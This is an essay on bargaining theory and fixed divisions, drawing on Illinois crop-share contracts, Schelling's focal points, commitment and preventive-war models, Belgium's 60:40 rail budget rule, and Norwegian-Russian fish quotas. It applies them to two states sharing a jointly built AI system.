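Outside the laboratory, obvious shares can last for a long time. Many Illinois landowners let a tenant farm their land in exchange for part of the crop. The two could agree on 54% or 61%, and they can change the terms with each new contract. Young and Burke (2000), in *Competition and Custom in Economic Contracts*, analysed 935 of these contracts from a 1995 survey and found that hardly any used such numbers.

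| Tenant's share of the corn | North (781 farms) | South (142 farms) |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 94.8% | 14.0% |
| Three fifths | 2.3% | 31.0% |
| Two thirds | 1.7% | 53.5% |

Soil is better in the north on average, so a tenant there can earn a living from a smaller share. But soil also varies within each region, and shares barely respond to this, even though the best farms in a county can be nearly twice as productive as the worst. *The Terms of Agricultural Contracts* (Burke and Young, 2000) compared farms with similar soil on either side of the north-south line and found that southern tenants got about 12 percentage points more of the crop, although farm wages were lower in the south.

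Young and Burke explain the pattern with a model in which landlords care about their income but also prefer terms that their neighbours use. In its simplest form, the most likely pattern of contracts in the long run is the one that maximises

$$r + \gamma c$$

where $r$ is the landlords' total income, $c$ is the number of neighbouring pairs with the same contract, and $\gamma$ is the strength of the wish to conform. In their example, an acre yields $85, $70 or $60 depending on the soil, and a tenant won't work it for less than $32. If nobody cares about conforming, tenants get 40%, 50% or 60%, according to the soil. If people care enough, almost everyone in the north uses 50% and almost everyone in the south uses 60%.

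Even a very strong wish to conform doesn't produce a single statewide share. On the poorest land, half of $60 is only $30, so a statewide share would have to be at least 60% to keep tenants there. That would cost northern landlords a lot, while two customs only cause friction along the border. Custom in the model therefore responds to the economic conditions of a whole region rather than a single farm, and it changes in large steps.

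Owners of good land lose under fixed shares. Burke (2015), in *The Distributional Effects of Contractual Norms*, used farm accounts from 1980 to 1994 and found that a tenant's net income rose by about $5.60 an acre for every ten-point increase in soil quality. That is 15% of the median income of about $37 an acre, or $2,800 a year on 500 acres.

Burke found that harvests rose no faster with soil quality than the soil alone could explain, so tenants on better land don't seem to have been better farmers. Tenants' incomes were also no more variable on better soil, so the extra money wasn't a reward for risk. If landlords were paying it to avoid searching for new tenants, a search would have to cost the owner of a typical farm at least $64,000, more than three times what the tenant earned in a year.

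Burke suggests that landlords may still benefit from accepting the custom. Haggling takes time and can damage a relationship that has to last, and a landlord who insists on unusual terms may look difficult to work with. This is plausible, but Burke measured only what the custom costs landlords, not what it saves them.

The Illinois evidence supports the claim that obvious shares can survive large differences in what the parties contribute, but it is less useful for judging whether A and B could keep to such a share. A landlord who asks for 55% is departing from what hundreds of neighbours do, and the tenant can point to them. Two states that share a unique AI system have no comparable pairs to point to, so $c$ is zero and they can appeal only to their own past.

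### Several obvious rules at once

For two similar parties, one half is the obvious share. With more parties, or very different ones, several rules can be equally obvious. Suppose states D, E and F must divide 100 units. D has 60% of the people, E has 30% and F has 10%. D paid 30% of the costs, E paid 55% and F paid 15%.

| Rule | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares per state | 33 | 33 | 33 |
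| Equal shares per person | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Shares in proportion to contribution | 30 | 55 | 15 |

All three rules are simple, familiar and easy to defend, and each state favours a different one. If D proposes equal shares per person, asking "If not here, where?" won't help its case, because E and F can each answer with the rule they prefer.

The states can't settle the matter by voting either. If each has one vote, equal shares per state beat either alternative by two to one. If votes follow population, D has a majority and chooses equal shares per person. If votes follow contribution, E has a majority and chooses shares by contribution. Each rule wins under its own voting system, so the states would have to agree on a rule before they could agree on how to vote. Forethought's proposal for a joint AGI project avoids this by tying votes to equity from the start, which already favours contribution.

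Schelling found that small differences in how he described a problem could change which rule people used. Two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to split a $25 tax bill without communicating. Most chose $10 and $15, in proportion to income. The problem has the same structure as the division of $100, where nearly everyone chose equal shares. When Schelling added details about family size and spending habits, most people went back to an equal split. He concluded that much of the skill in bargaining lies in shaping the question before talks begin, for instance by deciding whether the parties owe "dues" or "taxes". A party that dislikes the obvious answer can also raise so many other considerations that the answer no longer stands out.

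Information can have the same effect. In a 1982 experiment by Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan, which the survey by Isoni and colleagues describes, two players divided 100 lottery tickets, each of which gave a 1% chance of winning. One player's prize was larger than the other's. If the prizes were $20 and $5, an equal split of the tickets would give expected winnings of $10 and $2.50, while a 20:80 split would give each player $4. Agreements were near 50:50 when the player with the small prize didn't know both prizes. When that player did know, agreements moved towards equal expected winnings, often landing somewhere between the two splits.

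Division by contribution competes with equal division in much the same way. In a 1992 experiment by Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, pairs could earn £10 by pooling four aces, which the experimenters had dealt to them at random. When each player held two aces, 95% claimed £5. When one held three and the other held one, only about half claimed £5. A third of those with one ace claimed £2.50, but only 12% of those with three claimed the matching £7.50, and another 24% claimed £6. The proportional rule led some players with one ace to claim less than half, but it led few players with three to claim their full proportion, so some money went unclaimed.

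Rival rules are probably an even greater obstacle between countries, because people from different places may not find the same things obvious. In an experiment by Matthew Jackson and Yiqing Xing, also covered in the survey, participants from India were more likely than Americans to follow a prompt towards an unequal outcome, while Americans responded more strongly to a prompt towards an equal one.

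### An old number after power has shifted

An agreed share has an advantage over all of these rules because the parties have already used it. Schelling noticed that long negotiations over complicated formulas often end with equal shares, shares in proportion to some common measure, or the shares from an earlier agreement that has no logical connection to the new one. Precedent can therefore keep an old share conspicuous after the reasons for it have gone. Even if A is stronger than it was ten years ago, both states still remember the 50:50 split.

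What changes is how much A risks by challenging it. Suppose A demands a share $t$ instead of its present share $s$, and the partnership ends if B refuses. If $d$ is what A can make alone, the demand is worthwhile for A when the chance that B gives in is greater than

$$\frac{s - d}{t - d}$$

At the start, when $d$ is 30, demanding 60:40 instead of 50:50 is worthwhile for A only if it is at least 67% sure that B will accept. If A's fallback rises to 40, it needs to be only 50% sure, and at 45 only 33%. At 50, any chance is enough. A is then in the same position as the players in the 2025 experiment who could claim everything without risk, and many of them did. Meanwhile, B's own fallback has probably fallen, so B has more to lose by refusing and A has more reason to expect it to give in. The old division can therefore remain just as conspicuous while both parties have less reason to keep to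 it.

A fixed share is safer if the old division stays in force when a demand to change it fails, because the other party then risks nothing by refusing. But this protection comes from the default rule rather than the share itself.

Some numbers should also last better than others. Precedent and symmetry both support an equal split, such as the 50:50 division of cod between Norway and the Soviet Union in the 1970s. If A and B had fixed their shares at 63:37 to match their strength at the time, only precedent would support that split once their strength changed, because the original argument would then favor a different one. A number chosen to fit the balance of power precisely may therefore be harder to defend later than a cruder one.

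When the parties abandon an obvious share, they are unlikely to adjust it by only a few points. If A could make 60 alone and B nothing, A would accept anything above 60:40, and the obvious candidates are two thirds, three quarters and four fifths. Illinois landlords and tenants make the same kind of jump when half no longer works. Young and Burke open their paper with the economist Alfred Marshall's comparison of custom to raindrops hanging from a window frame, which stay still until someone shakes the window and then all fall together. B may therefore get little warning before it loses a large part of its share, and if A and B can't agree on the next fraction, they may lose the partnership as well.

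## Commitment: what keeps a party to its share when power shifts

Once A is strong enough to win a 70:30 split, the old 50:50 split lasts only if A can't abandon it or prefers to keep it. *Precommitment* means deliberately limiting one's own later choices. A *credible commitment* is a promise that others have reason to believe will be kept, even when keeping it means giving something up.

### Gaining by giving up a choice

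A negotiator can gain by being unable to give way. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, describes a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and a seller who knows this. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person, and will forfeit $5,000 if the price is above $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost the buyer $22,000 in all, so the seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale. Union leaders do something similar when they stir up their members until the leaders would lose their posts if they accepted a low wage.

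The seller can try to undo the commitment by offering the third person a small sum to cancel the bet and threatening to sell at $16,000 if they refuse, which would leave them with nothing. The bet therefore moves the negotiation to the third person, and it works only if that person is hard to reach or has their own reasons to refuse.

These commitments serve the person who makes them. Schelling treats promises separately because they protect the other side. A company's "right" to be sued helps it borrow, since few people would lend to a company they couldn't take to court.

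Some promises are hard to believe because everyone can see that breaking them will later make sense. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, give the example of a government that wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain. It can announce that it won't pay for dams there. But once the houses exist, protecting them is the best policy, and people who foresee this go ahead and build. Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, the public gains most if anyone may copy it, but an inventor who expects that has less reason to invent.

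Kydland and Prescott call a policy *consistent* if it is the best choice at each date, given what has already happened and that later choices will follow the same principle. They show that such a policy can do worse than a rule fixed in advance, even if the government makes no mistakes and everybody agrees on the aims. They recommend simple rules, so that a breach is obvious, and procedures that make the rules slow to change except in emergencies, such as a two-year delay before new rules take effect.

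A kept its engineers at home for the same reason, because B couldn't promise to leave the 50:50 split alone after the move. A binding promise would have helped both states, but they could have bound themselves to a formula instead of a number. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that a rule can require the same action in all circumstances or different actions in different ones. Kydland and Prescott's argument supports using either kind of rule instead of improvising.

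### Ulysses and the crew

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them not to release him, however much he begs. Elster (2000) notes in *Ulysses Unbound* that many writers have seen constitutions in a similar way, as a means for a people to protect itself against its own predictable tendency to make unwise decisions.

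Elster had used the story in an earlier book, *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), but came to doubt that it fits constitutions. The *Preface and Acknowledgments* (2000) to the later book credits the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who objected, "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster finds this too stark but closer to the truth than the older view. Even in the story, Ulysses constrained others as well as himself, by putting wax in the rowers' ears.

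Two states that sign a treaty each accept a limit on themselves in order to bind the other. Seip's remark is no objection to an ordinary contract like this. The remark matters more for the people who will live under the frozen share in 30 years and never signed anything. It is also a reason to look at who proposes the freeze. A state that expects to decline gains most from one, since the limit will fall mainly on its partner.

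The legal scholar Stephen Holmes defended constitutions on different grounds. In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988), he asks why a framework ratified two centuries ago should have such power over people's lives today. Kis (2009), in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, sets out the answer. Separate people can't decide anything together until they have settled how to decide, and if the procedure is always open to challenge, the losers of each vote can demand a different one. By fixing the procedure, the founders therefore limit later generations but also enable them to act. States D, E and F lacked such a procedure, and each possible voting system gave a different division of their 100 units.

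The philosopher Jeremy Waldron replied that a fixed procedure isn't precommitment in Ulysses's sense, because it isn't meant to rule out any particular decision. Some constitutions do rule out decisions, but Ulysses knows that his later wishes will be a kind of madness, whereas a later majority may have thought as carefully as the founders and simply disagree with them. Waldron denies that such disagreement is weakness of will. A delay would be enough to deal with panics, since they pass. Judges also differ from Ulysses's crew, because they have to interpret abstract principles, while the crew only carry out an order.

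Kis accepts these differences but rejects Waldron's conclusion. Even people who are always rational have a reason to bind themselves to one procedure if it is more likely than the alternatives to produce correct decisions. Kis adds that Waldron's objections would also count against elected parliaments, which Waldron supports, because representatives use their own judgment and may disagree with most citizens.

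For A and B, Waldron seems right about the share itself. When A asks for 70 after ten years, it is stronger, but its judgment isn't impaired, and its earlier government had no better view of what would be fair. Kis's reply supports fixing a procedure more than fixing a share, since nobody can easily show that 50:50 is more likely to be correct than 70:30. Holmes's argument also supports fixing how the states may reopen the division, but not the division itself.

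In the essay *Ulysses Unbound* (not Elster's book of the same title), Pelc (2026) asks how the crew know which Ulysses to trust. An AI would face the same question if A and B had told it to ignore later orders and A's next government then called the original weights a mistake.

The case for fixing the shares therefore has to rest on what each state gains when the other is bound. Elster (2003), in *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, calls this kind of precommitment strategic, to distinguish it from the kind that protects people from their own later passions.

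### Committing to a demand

When A vows to accept no less than 70, it commits to a demand before any deal exists, whereas a promise to keep to 50:50 commits it to a division that both states have already accepted. The first kind of commitment can prevent agreement. Schelling imagines a society in which the words "cross my heart" bind absolutely, so whoever says them first wins. But if people bargain by post, each may sign a binding letter before the other's arrives, and then no sale is possible.

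*Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2024) models this with three or more players. Before each round, every player may declare a minimum share. Each declaration becomes binding with a fixed probability and otherwise fails, perhaps because new information gives the player an excuse to retreat. The players then bargain as in Baron and Ferejohn's model.

If everyone must consent, there is always an equilibrium in which all players make extreme demands, each hoping that the others' declarations will fail. A player who asked for less would make a deal more likely but do worse on balance. In this equilibrium, the players agree only when at most one declaration sticks. If each sticks half the time, the chance of agreement in any round is 50% with three players, 19% with five and 1% with ten. When declarations are unlikely enough to stick, every equilibrium of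 the type that Miettinen and Vanberg study involves delay.

The delay disappears if a deal can pass with even one vote against it. The proposer can then leave out whoever demands most, so the players compete to demand less. But this doesn't help A and B, because with only two parties, one of them would decide alone. In larger groups, the rule doesn't settle who is left out of the winning coalition.

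A past agreement can discourage extreme demands. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei 2025) models two players who divide a new sum every period. Each can stay flexible or pay a small cost to insist on a share of at least half. If their demands clash, they lose that period's sum. If both stay flexible, they divide it as they did the last time they avoided a clash.

Pei first considers a default that doesn't depend on what the players do, such as a permanent 50:50 split. With such a default, nobody ever insists on less than the whole sum. A player gains nothing by paying to insist on half, because staying flexible is free and gives the same result against a flexible opponent. The opponent reasons the same way, and so will either be flexible or insist on more than half. A player who makes a demand should therefore ask for everything, since that is the best demand against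 a flexible opponent and any demand will clash with an opponent who insists on more than half. If satisfaction rises with the square root of what a player gets, an equal split gives the two players a total satisfaction of 1.41 each period, while the equilibria with a fixed default give them at most 1.

When the default follows the last peaceful division, a player has reason to insist on half, because one who stays flexible may lose everything this time and also set a precedent for the next. Pei shows that if the players are patient and lose little by insisting, there are equilibria in which both demand exactly half in almost every period. These equilibria don't depend on either player threatening to waste large sums, a threat both would later want to withdraw.

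That result gives only limited support to equal shares. Pei proves that such equilibria exist, but there are others too, and the two players are identical and neither ever becomes stronger. The model does suggest that a number written down as a mere default gives B little protection, since the fair share survives because both players keep making sacrifices to defend it.

Dziuda and Loeper's argument for a fixed default doesn't apply to Pei's model, because its players only divide a constant sum and so have no useful reforms to block.

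### When keeping a share pays

When no court can enforce an agreed division, A will keep to it only if doing so is worth more to A than breaking it. Schelling observed that many agreements hold only because cheating would destroy future opportunities worth more than the immediate gain.

Suppose A can seize more than its share for one year before the partnership ends. Let $s$ be what A receives each year under the agreement, $d$ what it gets in the year of the grab, and $c$ what it gets in every later year, once the two states are in conflict. (Here $d$ is the proceeds of the grab, while $c$ is A's fallback.) Let $\delta$ be A's patience, meaning the value to A today of one unit that arrives next year. Keeping the agreement forever is worth $s/(1-\delta)$, and grabbing is worth $d + \delta c/(1-\delta)$. Keeping is at least as good if

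$$s \ge (1-\delta)d + \delta c, \quad \text{which means} \quad \delta \ge \frac{d-s}{d-c}$$

| Agreed share $s$ | Grab $d$ | Conflict $c$ | Patience needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80 | 30 | 0.6 |
| 50 | 90 | 45 | 0.89 |
| 50 | 80 | 50 | No patience is enough |

In the first case, A keeps its word if it values a unit next year at least 60% as much as a unit now, and most governments easily meet that threshold. In the second case, A has become stronger and the threshold is 89%. Patience here includes the chance that the arrangement lasts. If A sees a 15% risk each year that the joint system will become obsolete, its patience can't exceed 85%, which is below the second threshold, so it will grab even though the agreement gives it more each year than conflict does. Once $c$ reaches 50, A loses nothing after the first year, so any extra gain from grabbing is enough to tempt it.

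Schelling suggested dividing a large exchange into many small ones, so that neither side ever risks much. The formula shows how much this helps. If B can detect a grab within a month and respond at once, the 0.89 in the second case applies to months, and A need only value next year's units at about a quarter of this year's. But faster detection doesn't help if A gets as much from conflict as from the agreement, or if the grab gives A a lasting advantage, such as control of the AI itself, because that raises $c$.

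If both states know that A will leave in the fifth year, B has nothing to lose by grabbing in the fourth. A, expecting this, should grab in the third, and the agreement unravels back to the first day. This is less likely if the date is uncertain, or if the states expect to renegotiate in the fifth year instead of parting. A promise never to reopen the shares can therefore weaken the agreement it is meant to protect.

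### Why a declining party may fight early

B may act before A breaks its word. The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell explained how two states that know everything about each other can still go to war when one is growing stronger. The declining state would accept peace on today's terms, but the rising state can't credibly promise to keep offering them once it is stronger. Chadefaux (2011) notes in *Bargaining over power* that the historian A. J. P. Taylor believed every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

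Suppose A and B divide 100 units a year for two years and value both years equally. A war in either year gives the winner everything from then on and costs each side 10. A has a 30% chance of winning a war this year and a 90% chance next year. If B fights now, it expects 70% of 200, less 10, which is 130. If B waits, A can expect 80 from fighting next year, so B can count on at most 20. Even if A gives B all 100 units this year, B gets at most 120 in total and would rather fight now.

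In Powell's general condition, let $F_t$ be what the rising side could secure by fighting now, counting all later years, and $F_{t+1}$ what it could secure by fighting one period later. Let $W$ be what a war now would waste. Peace is impossible if

$$\delta F_{t+1} - F_t > W$$

With $\delta$ equal to 1, A's figure rises by 30, from 50 to 80. That is more than the 20 a war wastes, so the states fight. If A's chance rose only to 70%, its figure would be 60 and a peaceful division would be possible, provided that A took no more next year than it could win by force. A smaller rise can lead to war if A can dictate terms each year and leave B with only what B could get by fighting. Chadefaux's two-year model makes that assumption, and in it war is certain once A's chance more than doubles, which here means above 60%.

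A credible frozen share would prevent this war. If A received 30 and B 70 in both years, A would get 60 in total instead of the 50 it expects from fighting now, and B would get 140 instead of 130. Any freeze that gives B between 65 and 75 a year is at least as good as war for both. This is the strongest argument for freezing, because war can destroy far more than haggling does, and it applies even when states are fully informed and bargain skilfully.

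However, the obvious share doesn't always prevent an early war. Freezing the split at 50:50 would give B only 100 over the two years, so B would still attack. To remove that motive, the share has to reflect the parties' initial strength. In the original example A and B started as equals, and 50:50 was both obvious and acceptable. When the parties start out unequal, they may have to choose between a share that is easy to agree on and one that prevents war.

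The freeze must also be credible. In the second year, A could get 80 by fighting but only 30 by keeping its promise. B can work this out in the first year, so A's promise alone won't reassure B.

### Who could hold A to its word

An outside power could punish A for breaking the agreement, but it would have to be stronger than A and not want the 100 units for itself. Great powers rarely have such a neighbour, although a jointly built AI might one day do this.

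A could instead leave a deposit that it forfeits if it breaks the agreement. Suppose A's fallback has risen to 60 a year, its patience is 0.9 and a grab yields 80. Leaving is worth 620 to A and staying is worth 500, so the deposit has to be at least 120, more than two years of A's share. Whoever holds the deposit is in the same position as the third party in Schelling's house sale, since A can offer them part of the money to release the rest. Schelling imagined institutions that specialise in holding such commitments and would go out of business if they ever renegotiated one. In earlier times, rulers exchanged hostages for the same purpose.

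The parties can also destroy whatever makes cheating attractive. Schelling noted that two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to destroy its military usefulness.

The parties could also give B the means to defend its own share, such as a switch that stops the joint AI, so that A would gain less from seizing that share. Paine (2024), in *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing*, analyses this kind of remedy for a ruler facing an opposition that can sometimes revolt. The ruler can make temporary payments or share power permanently. Sharing power guarantees the opposition a minimum income and, in one version of the model, makes it harder for the ruler to take that income back, which can make the ruler's promise self-enforcing.

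But the same concession improves the opposition's chance of overthrowing the ruler. The opposition can't promise not to use its new strength to ask for more, so the ruler may choose to fight now from a strong position rather than bargain later from a weak one. Paine gives the example of Chad, where a 1979 agreement divided the presidency, vice presidency and defence ministry among three warring parties. The defence minister used his troops to attack the government and had won by 1982. Similarly, B's switch protects B's 50 units, but B can also use it to demand 60 by threatening to stop the system.

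### Bargaining over power itself

Chadefaux asks why a rising state that can't promise restraint doesn't give up some of its future strength. In the basic model, two states negotiate over both territory and the resources that decide who would win a war. War then never happens, however large or fast the expected shift in power.

Suppose that in the two-year example A agrees to limits on its forces that keep its chance of winning at 30%. B could then get 60 by fighting next year, so A has to leave it 60. To match the 130 that B expects from fighting now, A must also give it 70 this year. A keeps 30 this year and 40 next year, for a total of 70, compared with 50 from an immediate war. The limits prevent A from gaining the strength that it would have to refrain from using under a frozen share.

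States have often made such bargains. After the First World War, the United States was building a fleet that would soon have overtaken Britain's. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five powers limited their navies, and the Americans destroyed ships they had already built or begun. The European Coal and Steel Community, founded by treaty in 1951, placed French and German production of coal and steel, both essential for war, under a common authority. The authority could fine members but had no force of its own. Chadefaux argues that it was still useful, because monitoring would give early warning of any attempt to rearm, and Germany could keep growing without alarming France.

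The remedy works less well when the same resource provides both wealth and power. Chadefaux doubts that China would slow its economic growth just to reassure its neighbours. In such cases, a patient rising state can make concessions now because it expects to recover what it gives up. An impatient one won't, and a patient neighbour in decline may then decide to fight.

A state that disarms to calm one neighbour also becomes weaker against all the rest, and in Chadefaux's three-player model this can make war the better choice. Russia's victories over Turkey had alarmed Austria, and in 1772 Russia, Prussia and Austria restored the balance between them by taking territory from Poland.

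Leaders may also be unable to win support for an agreement in their own country. In 1930 the Japanese prime minister, Osachi Hamaguchi, signed a second naval agreement. Many in the army and on the political right saw it as treason, and someone tried to assassinate him the same year. Even if a government survives such a deal, its successor may value weapons for their own sake and abandon the limits.

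Finally, some kinds of power can't be divided into small amounts. A country's first nuclear weapon changes its position all at once, so the country may have to offer its rival either too much or too little. Training and knowledge are even harder to hand over, though Chadefaux thinks this matters less than it seems because they work mainly in combination with material resources. If that also holds for A, whose advantage comes from better chips, the states could agree to limit how many chips A runs and let B count them, even though A can't give up its knowledge of how to make them.

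## Evidence from railway budgets and shared fish stocks

For many years Belgium's federal parliament accepted railway investment plans only if Flanders got 60% of the money and Wallonia got 40%. In *The Political Economy of Fixed Regional Public Expenditure Shares*, Proost and Zaporozhets (2013) estimated that this rule costs surprisingly little. Economists tend to find such rules senseless because the split doesn't depend on where new track would do the most good.

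### Belgium's 60:40 rule

Proost and Zaporozhets compare three ways of deciding how much each region gets. In the first, a planner picks the investments with the largest total benefit after costs. In the second, each region chooses its own investment and federal taxpayers pay for it, which economists call a *common pool*. In the third, the fixed rule, only the total budget is left to decide, and all of it is split 60:40. The comparison excludes Brussels because its lines serve the whole country.

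Proost and Zaporozhets assume that a region's benefit from track rises with the square root of its investment, so four times the investment brings twice the benefit. They also assume that a given investment is worth 1.54 times as much in Flanders, in proportion to its greater number of people per kilometre of track, and that building costs 15% less there because Wallonia is hillier. They then fit the model to the €532.6 million that Belgium invested in 2001. In the ideal plan, Flanders gets 77% of the investment and Wallonia 23%. Because building is cheaper in Flanders, its part takes only 73.5% of the money, compared with its fixed share of 60%.

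| Who decides | Flanders' welfare (€m) | Wallonia's welfare (€m) | Both (€m) | Share of the best attainable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal planner | 459 | 95 | 553 | 100% |
| Each region, from a common pool | 46 | 111 | 157 | 28% |
| Both regions, at 60:40 | 381 | 161 | 542 | 98% |
| Flanders alone, at 60:40 | 381 | 159 | 540 | 98% |
| Wallonia alone, at 60:40 | 375 | 163 | 538 | 97% |

The common pool does badly because each region pays only part of the cost of its own track. Wallonia has 36% of the two regions' people, so its taxpayers cover about 36 cents of each federal euro, and it gains from any project worth more than that to Walloons. Under the fixed rule, every 40 cents invested in Wallonia must be matched by 60 cents in Flanders. Walloon taxpayers then pay about 36 cents for 40 cents of investment, which is nearly the full price, and Flemish taxpayers pay about 64 cents for 60,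 which is slightly more than the full price. Because each region bears roughly the full cost of its own investment, the total comes out about right even when one region sets it alone.

The rule works because the shares are close to what each region pays in tax. Shares based on need could do worse. With a need-based split of 73.5:26.5, Walloon taxpayers would pay 36 cents for every 26.5 cents invested in their region. If Wallonia set the total, it would invest too little, and by the model's formulas the two regions would reach only about 93% of the best attainable welfare.

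A wrong division also costs little in itself. Let $s$ be Flanders' share of the money and $s^*$ its ideal share. If the regions choose the total well, the assumed benefits put their welfare, as a fraction of the best attainable, at

$$\left(\sqrt{s\,s^*}+\sqrt{(1-s)(1-s^*)}\right)^2$$

With $s^*$ at 0.735, a 60:40 split gives 98% and a 50:50 split still gives 94%. Parliament would do as badly as the common pool only if it sent almost all the money to Wallonia.

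All these figures come from a model that assumes how much Belgians gained from their trains, rather than from measurements. When Proost and Zaporozhets assumed that benefits level off sooner, the common pool reached 87%, and when they assumed later, only 24%. The fixed rule stayed between 97% and 99.9%, so its good result depends much less on these assumptions than the size of its lead does. The 28% may even overstate how well the common pool performs. If Flanders pays 64% of each euro and Wallonia 36%, the model's own condition for regional spending implies that they invest almost four times the ideal total and together end up slightly worse off than if they had built nothing.

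A bigger limitation is that regions in a common pool spend without bargaining over how to divide it, so the pool doesn't represent renegotiation. The model still allows a rough comparison. Moving from 60:40 to the ideal plan would give the two regions €11 million more in total, but Flanders would gain €78 million and Wallonia would lose €66 million. If the regions lobbied over €70 million as states A and B did over their 20 units, they would waste half of it, or €35 million, for a combined gain of €11 million.

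Proost and Zaporozhets also ask why the regions would keep to a rule that is only a tradition. They adapt Baron and Ferejohn's model so that a region that breaks the rule ends it for good. If each region's share equals its chance of proposing, regions that care enough about the future will keep to the shares. A tacit share can also survive a fairly large shift in power, at least when the penalty for breaking it is permanent. With square-root benefits, for example, a region with 40% of the money would still keep to the rule if its chance of proposing rose to 60%, provided it was patient enough.

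### Half the cod each

Norway and the Soviet Union had less information when they divided the fish of the Barents Sea in the 1970s. Coastal states were then extending their fishing zones to 200 nautical miles. The two countries disagreed about where the border between their zones ran, and they didn't know how much of the cod lived on each side. Stokke, in *Management of Shared Fish Stocks in the Barents Sea*, attributes the 50:50 split of cod and haddock partly to past catches but mostly to a political need to agree on something. Half each was the obvious focal point. For capelin, a smaller fish that cod eat, the two countries waited for better data and in 1979 settled on 60:40 in Norway's favour.

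The fisheries ministers agreed on equal shares in 1975, and a joint commission has met every year since 1976 to decide how much fish the two fleets may catch in total. It does not renegotiate the shares. Stokke argues that this makes the yearly talks easier, because each side already knows what fraction it will get, now and later, and can concentrate on how many fish to leave in the sea. The shares also serve as a fallback if talks fail. Because they are percentages, they have worked with very different totals, from the low of 160,000 tonnes of cod set in 1989 to a million tonnes in 2013.

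According to the Joint Norwegian-Russian Fisheries Commission's *History*, the commission kept working through the end of the Soviet Union. It has so far survived the invasion of Ukraine too. In 2022 Norway closed all but three of its ports to Russian fishing vessels. In July 2025 it followed the EU in sanctioning two of the largest Russian fishing companies, which can no longer fish in Norwegian waters. Russia called this a gross violation of the two countries' fisheries agreements. The talks that autumn were the longest on record, according to *Norway, Russia reach agreement on Barents Sea fishing quotas* (Staalesen 2025). They ended shortly before Christmas with a cod quota of 285,000 tonnes for 2026, the lowest since 1991, and Norway did not ease the sanctions.

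The next round was quicker. The delegations met in Istanbul on 19 October 2026 and agreed within the week. Bye (2026) reports in *Norway and Russia Have Reached a Fisheries Agreement for 2027* that it was their first meeting in person since 2019, and that Norway's fisheries minister said the sanctions had again made the talks difficult. The 2027 quotas are 325,000 tonnes of cod, up 14%, and 180,336 tonnes of haddock, up 18%. Norway's share of the haddock is 88,973 tonnes, or 49%, according to Nilsen (2026) in *Norway and Russia agree to increase cod and haddock quotas*.

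The fixed shares may have helped the agreement survive 2025, when the two governments had many other disputes and a yearly argument over cod shares might well have ended it. But both governments also had strong reasons to agree whatever the shares were. Young cod grow up in Russian waters and move to Norwegian waters to spawn, so Russia could damage Norway's fishing by catching the fish small. Russia also benefits from the agreement because its vessels can take part of their quota in Norwegian waters, where the cod are larger and fewer fish fill the quota. Brown (2026), in *The Teetering State of Norwegian-Russian Management Cooperation of Northeast Arctic Cod Stocks*, puts the value of the fishery at nearly $3 billion a year. Many different divisions could be self-enforcing when both sides would lose that much from a breakdown.

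### What moved beneath the fixed shares

The two countries start from the 50:50 split and then swap quotas each year. Norway has usually received cod, shrimp and scallops and given larger quantities of less valuable fish in return, such as redfish and blue whiting. The swaps suit the two fleets, which have different boats and customers, but they also leave the countries something to bargain over.

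In *Splitting the Gains*, Stokke and Hoel (1991) found a growing bias in the overall exchange over roughly the first decade of the arrangement. This was mainly because the Soviet Union transferred less and less of its cod and haddock to Norway, while the quantities of fish it received from Norway hardly changed. Stokke and Hoel think the Soviet Union probably came to care more about keeping its own cod, which gave it the stronger bargaining position on that issue. They doubt that military strength explains the shift. The amounts Norway transferred may have stayed stable because negotiators had used roughly the same tonnages throughout the 1980s.

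With the cod split fixed at 50:50, bargaining therefore moved to the transfers, where the side with the stronger position could still gain. The tonnages that Norway gave had also become more or less fixed, which favoured the other side. A state that agrees to equal shares but leaves everything else open may find after ten years that it still has half of the cod but the overall deal has become worse for it.

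Actual catches have also strayed from the agreed shares. After the Soviet Union broke up, Russian vessels began landing most of their fish abroad, and Russian inspectors lost track of it. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which advises governments on catches, estimated that up to a quarter of the 1992 harvest was unreported and above quota. Russian vessels took most of this unreported fish. Norway complained, and Russia accepted a series of Norwegian proposals for sharing landing and inspection data. Neither side tried to reopen the 50:50 split, although Norway might reasonably have asked for compensation in fish.

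Secure shares did not guarantee careful fishing either, because parties that don't argue about the division can still agree to catch too much. Stokke and Hoel judged the arrangement a political success that had failed to meet its conservation goals in the 1980s.

### Mackerel after the fish moved

North-East Atlantic mackerel also once had an accepted division, with the EU, Norway and the Faroe Islands sharing most of it from 1999. Around 2006, the mackerel began to move north-west in summer. Iceland's catch rose from 363 tonnes in 2005 to 112,286 tonnes in 2008, when it was 18% of the total, according to ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14* (2025).

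Østhagen, Spijkers and Totland (2020), in *Collapse of cooperation*, explain why the parties couldn't adjust. The yearly negotiations gave Iceland less than 2,000 tonnes, or 0.31% of the total. Iceland demanded 16%, arguing that this much of the stock now belonged to its waters, while Norway put the figure at about 5%. Norway and the EU believed the fish would eventually go back, so they saw little reason to give up part of their shares permanently. Iceland's government had little room to accept less, because fishing is a large part of the country's economy and its banks had just collapsed. All the parties held out, expecting better terms later.

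Iceland's fallback, in the terms of the two-state example, had risen from almost nothing to more than 100,000 tonnes, while its share under the old division stayed near zero. Appealing to that division could not have made it worthwhile for Iceland to stay within it.

The Faroe Islands also left the common quota and raised their own catch. The EU banned imports of Faroese mackerel and herring in 2013 and lifted the ban the next year, after the EU, Norway and the Faroes agreed on a new arrangement. The arrangement raised the Faroese share from 5% to about 15% and left Iceland out. It covered 2014 to 2018, and the three later extended it to 2020. When it ended, restraint weakened further. Norway's catch rose from 23% of the scientifically advised total in 2020 to 32% in 2021.

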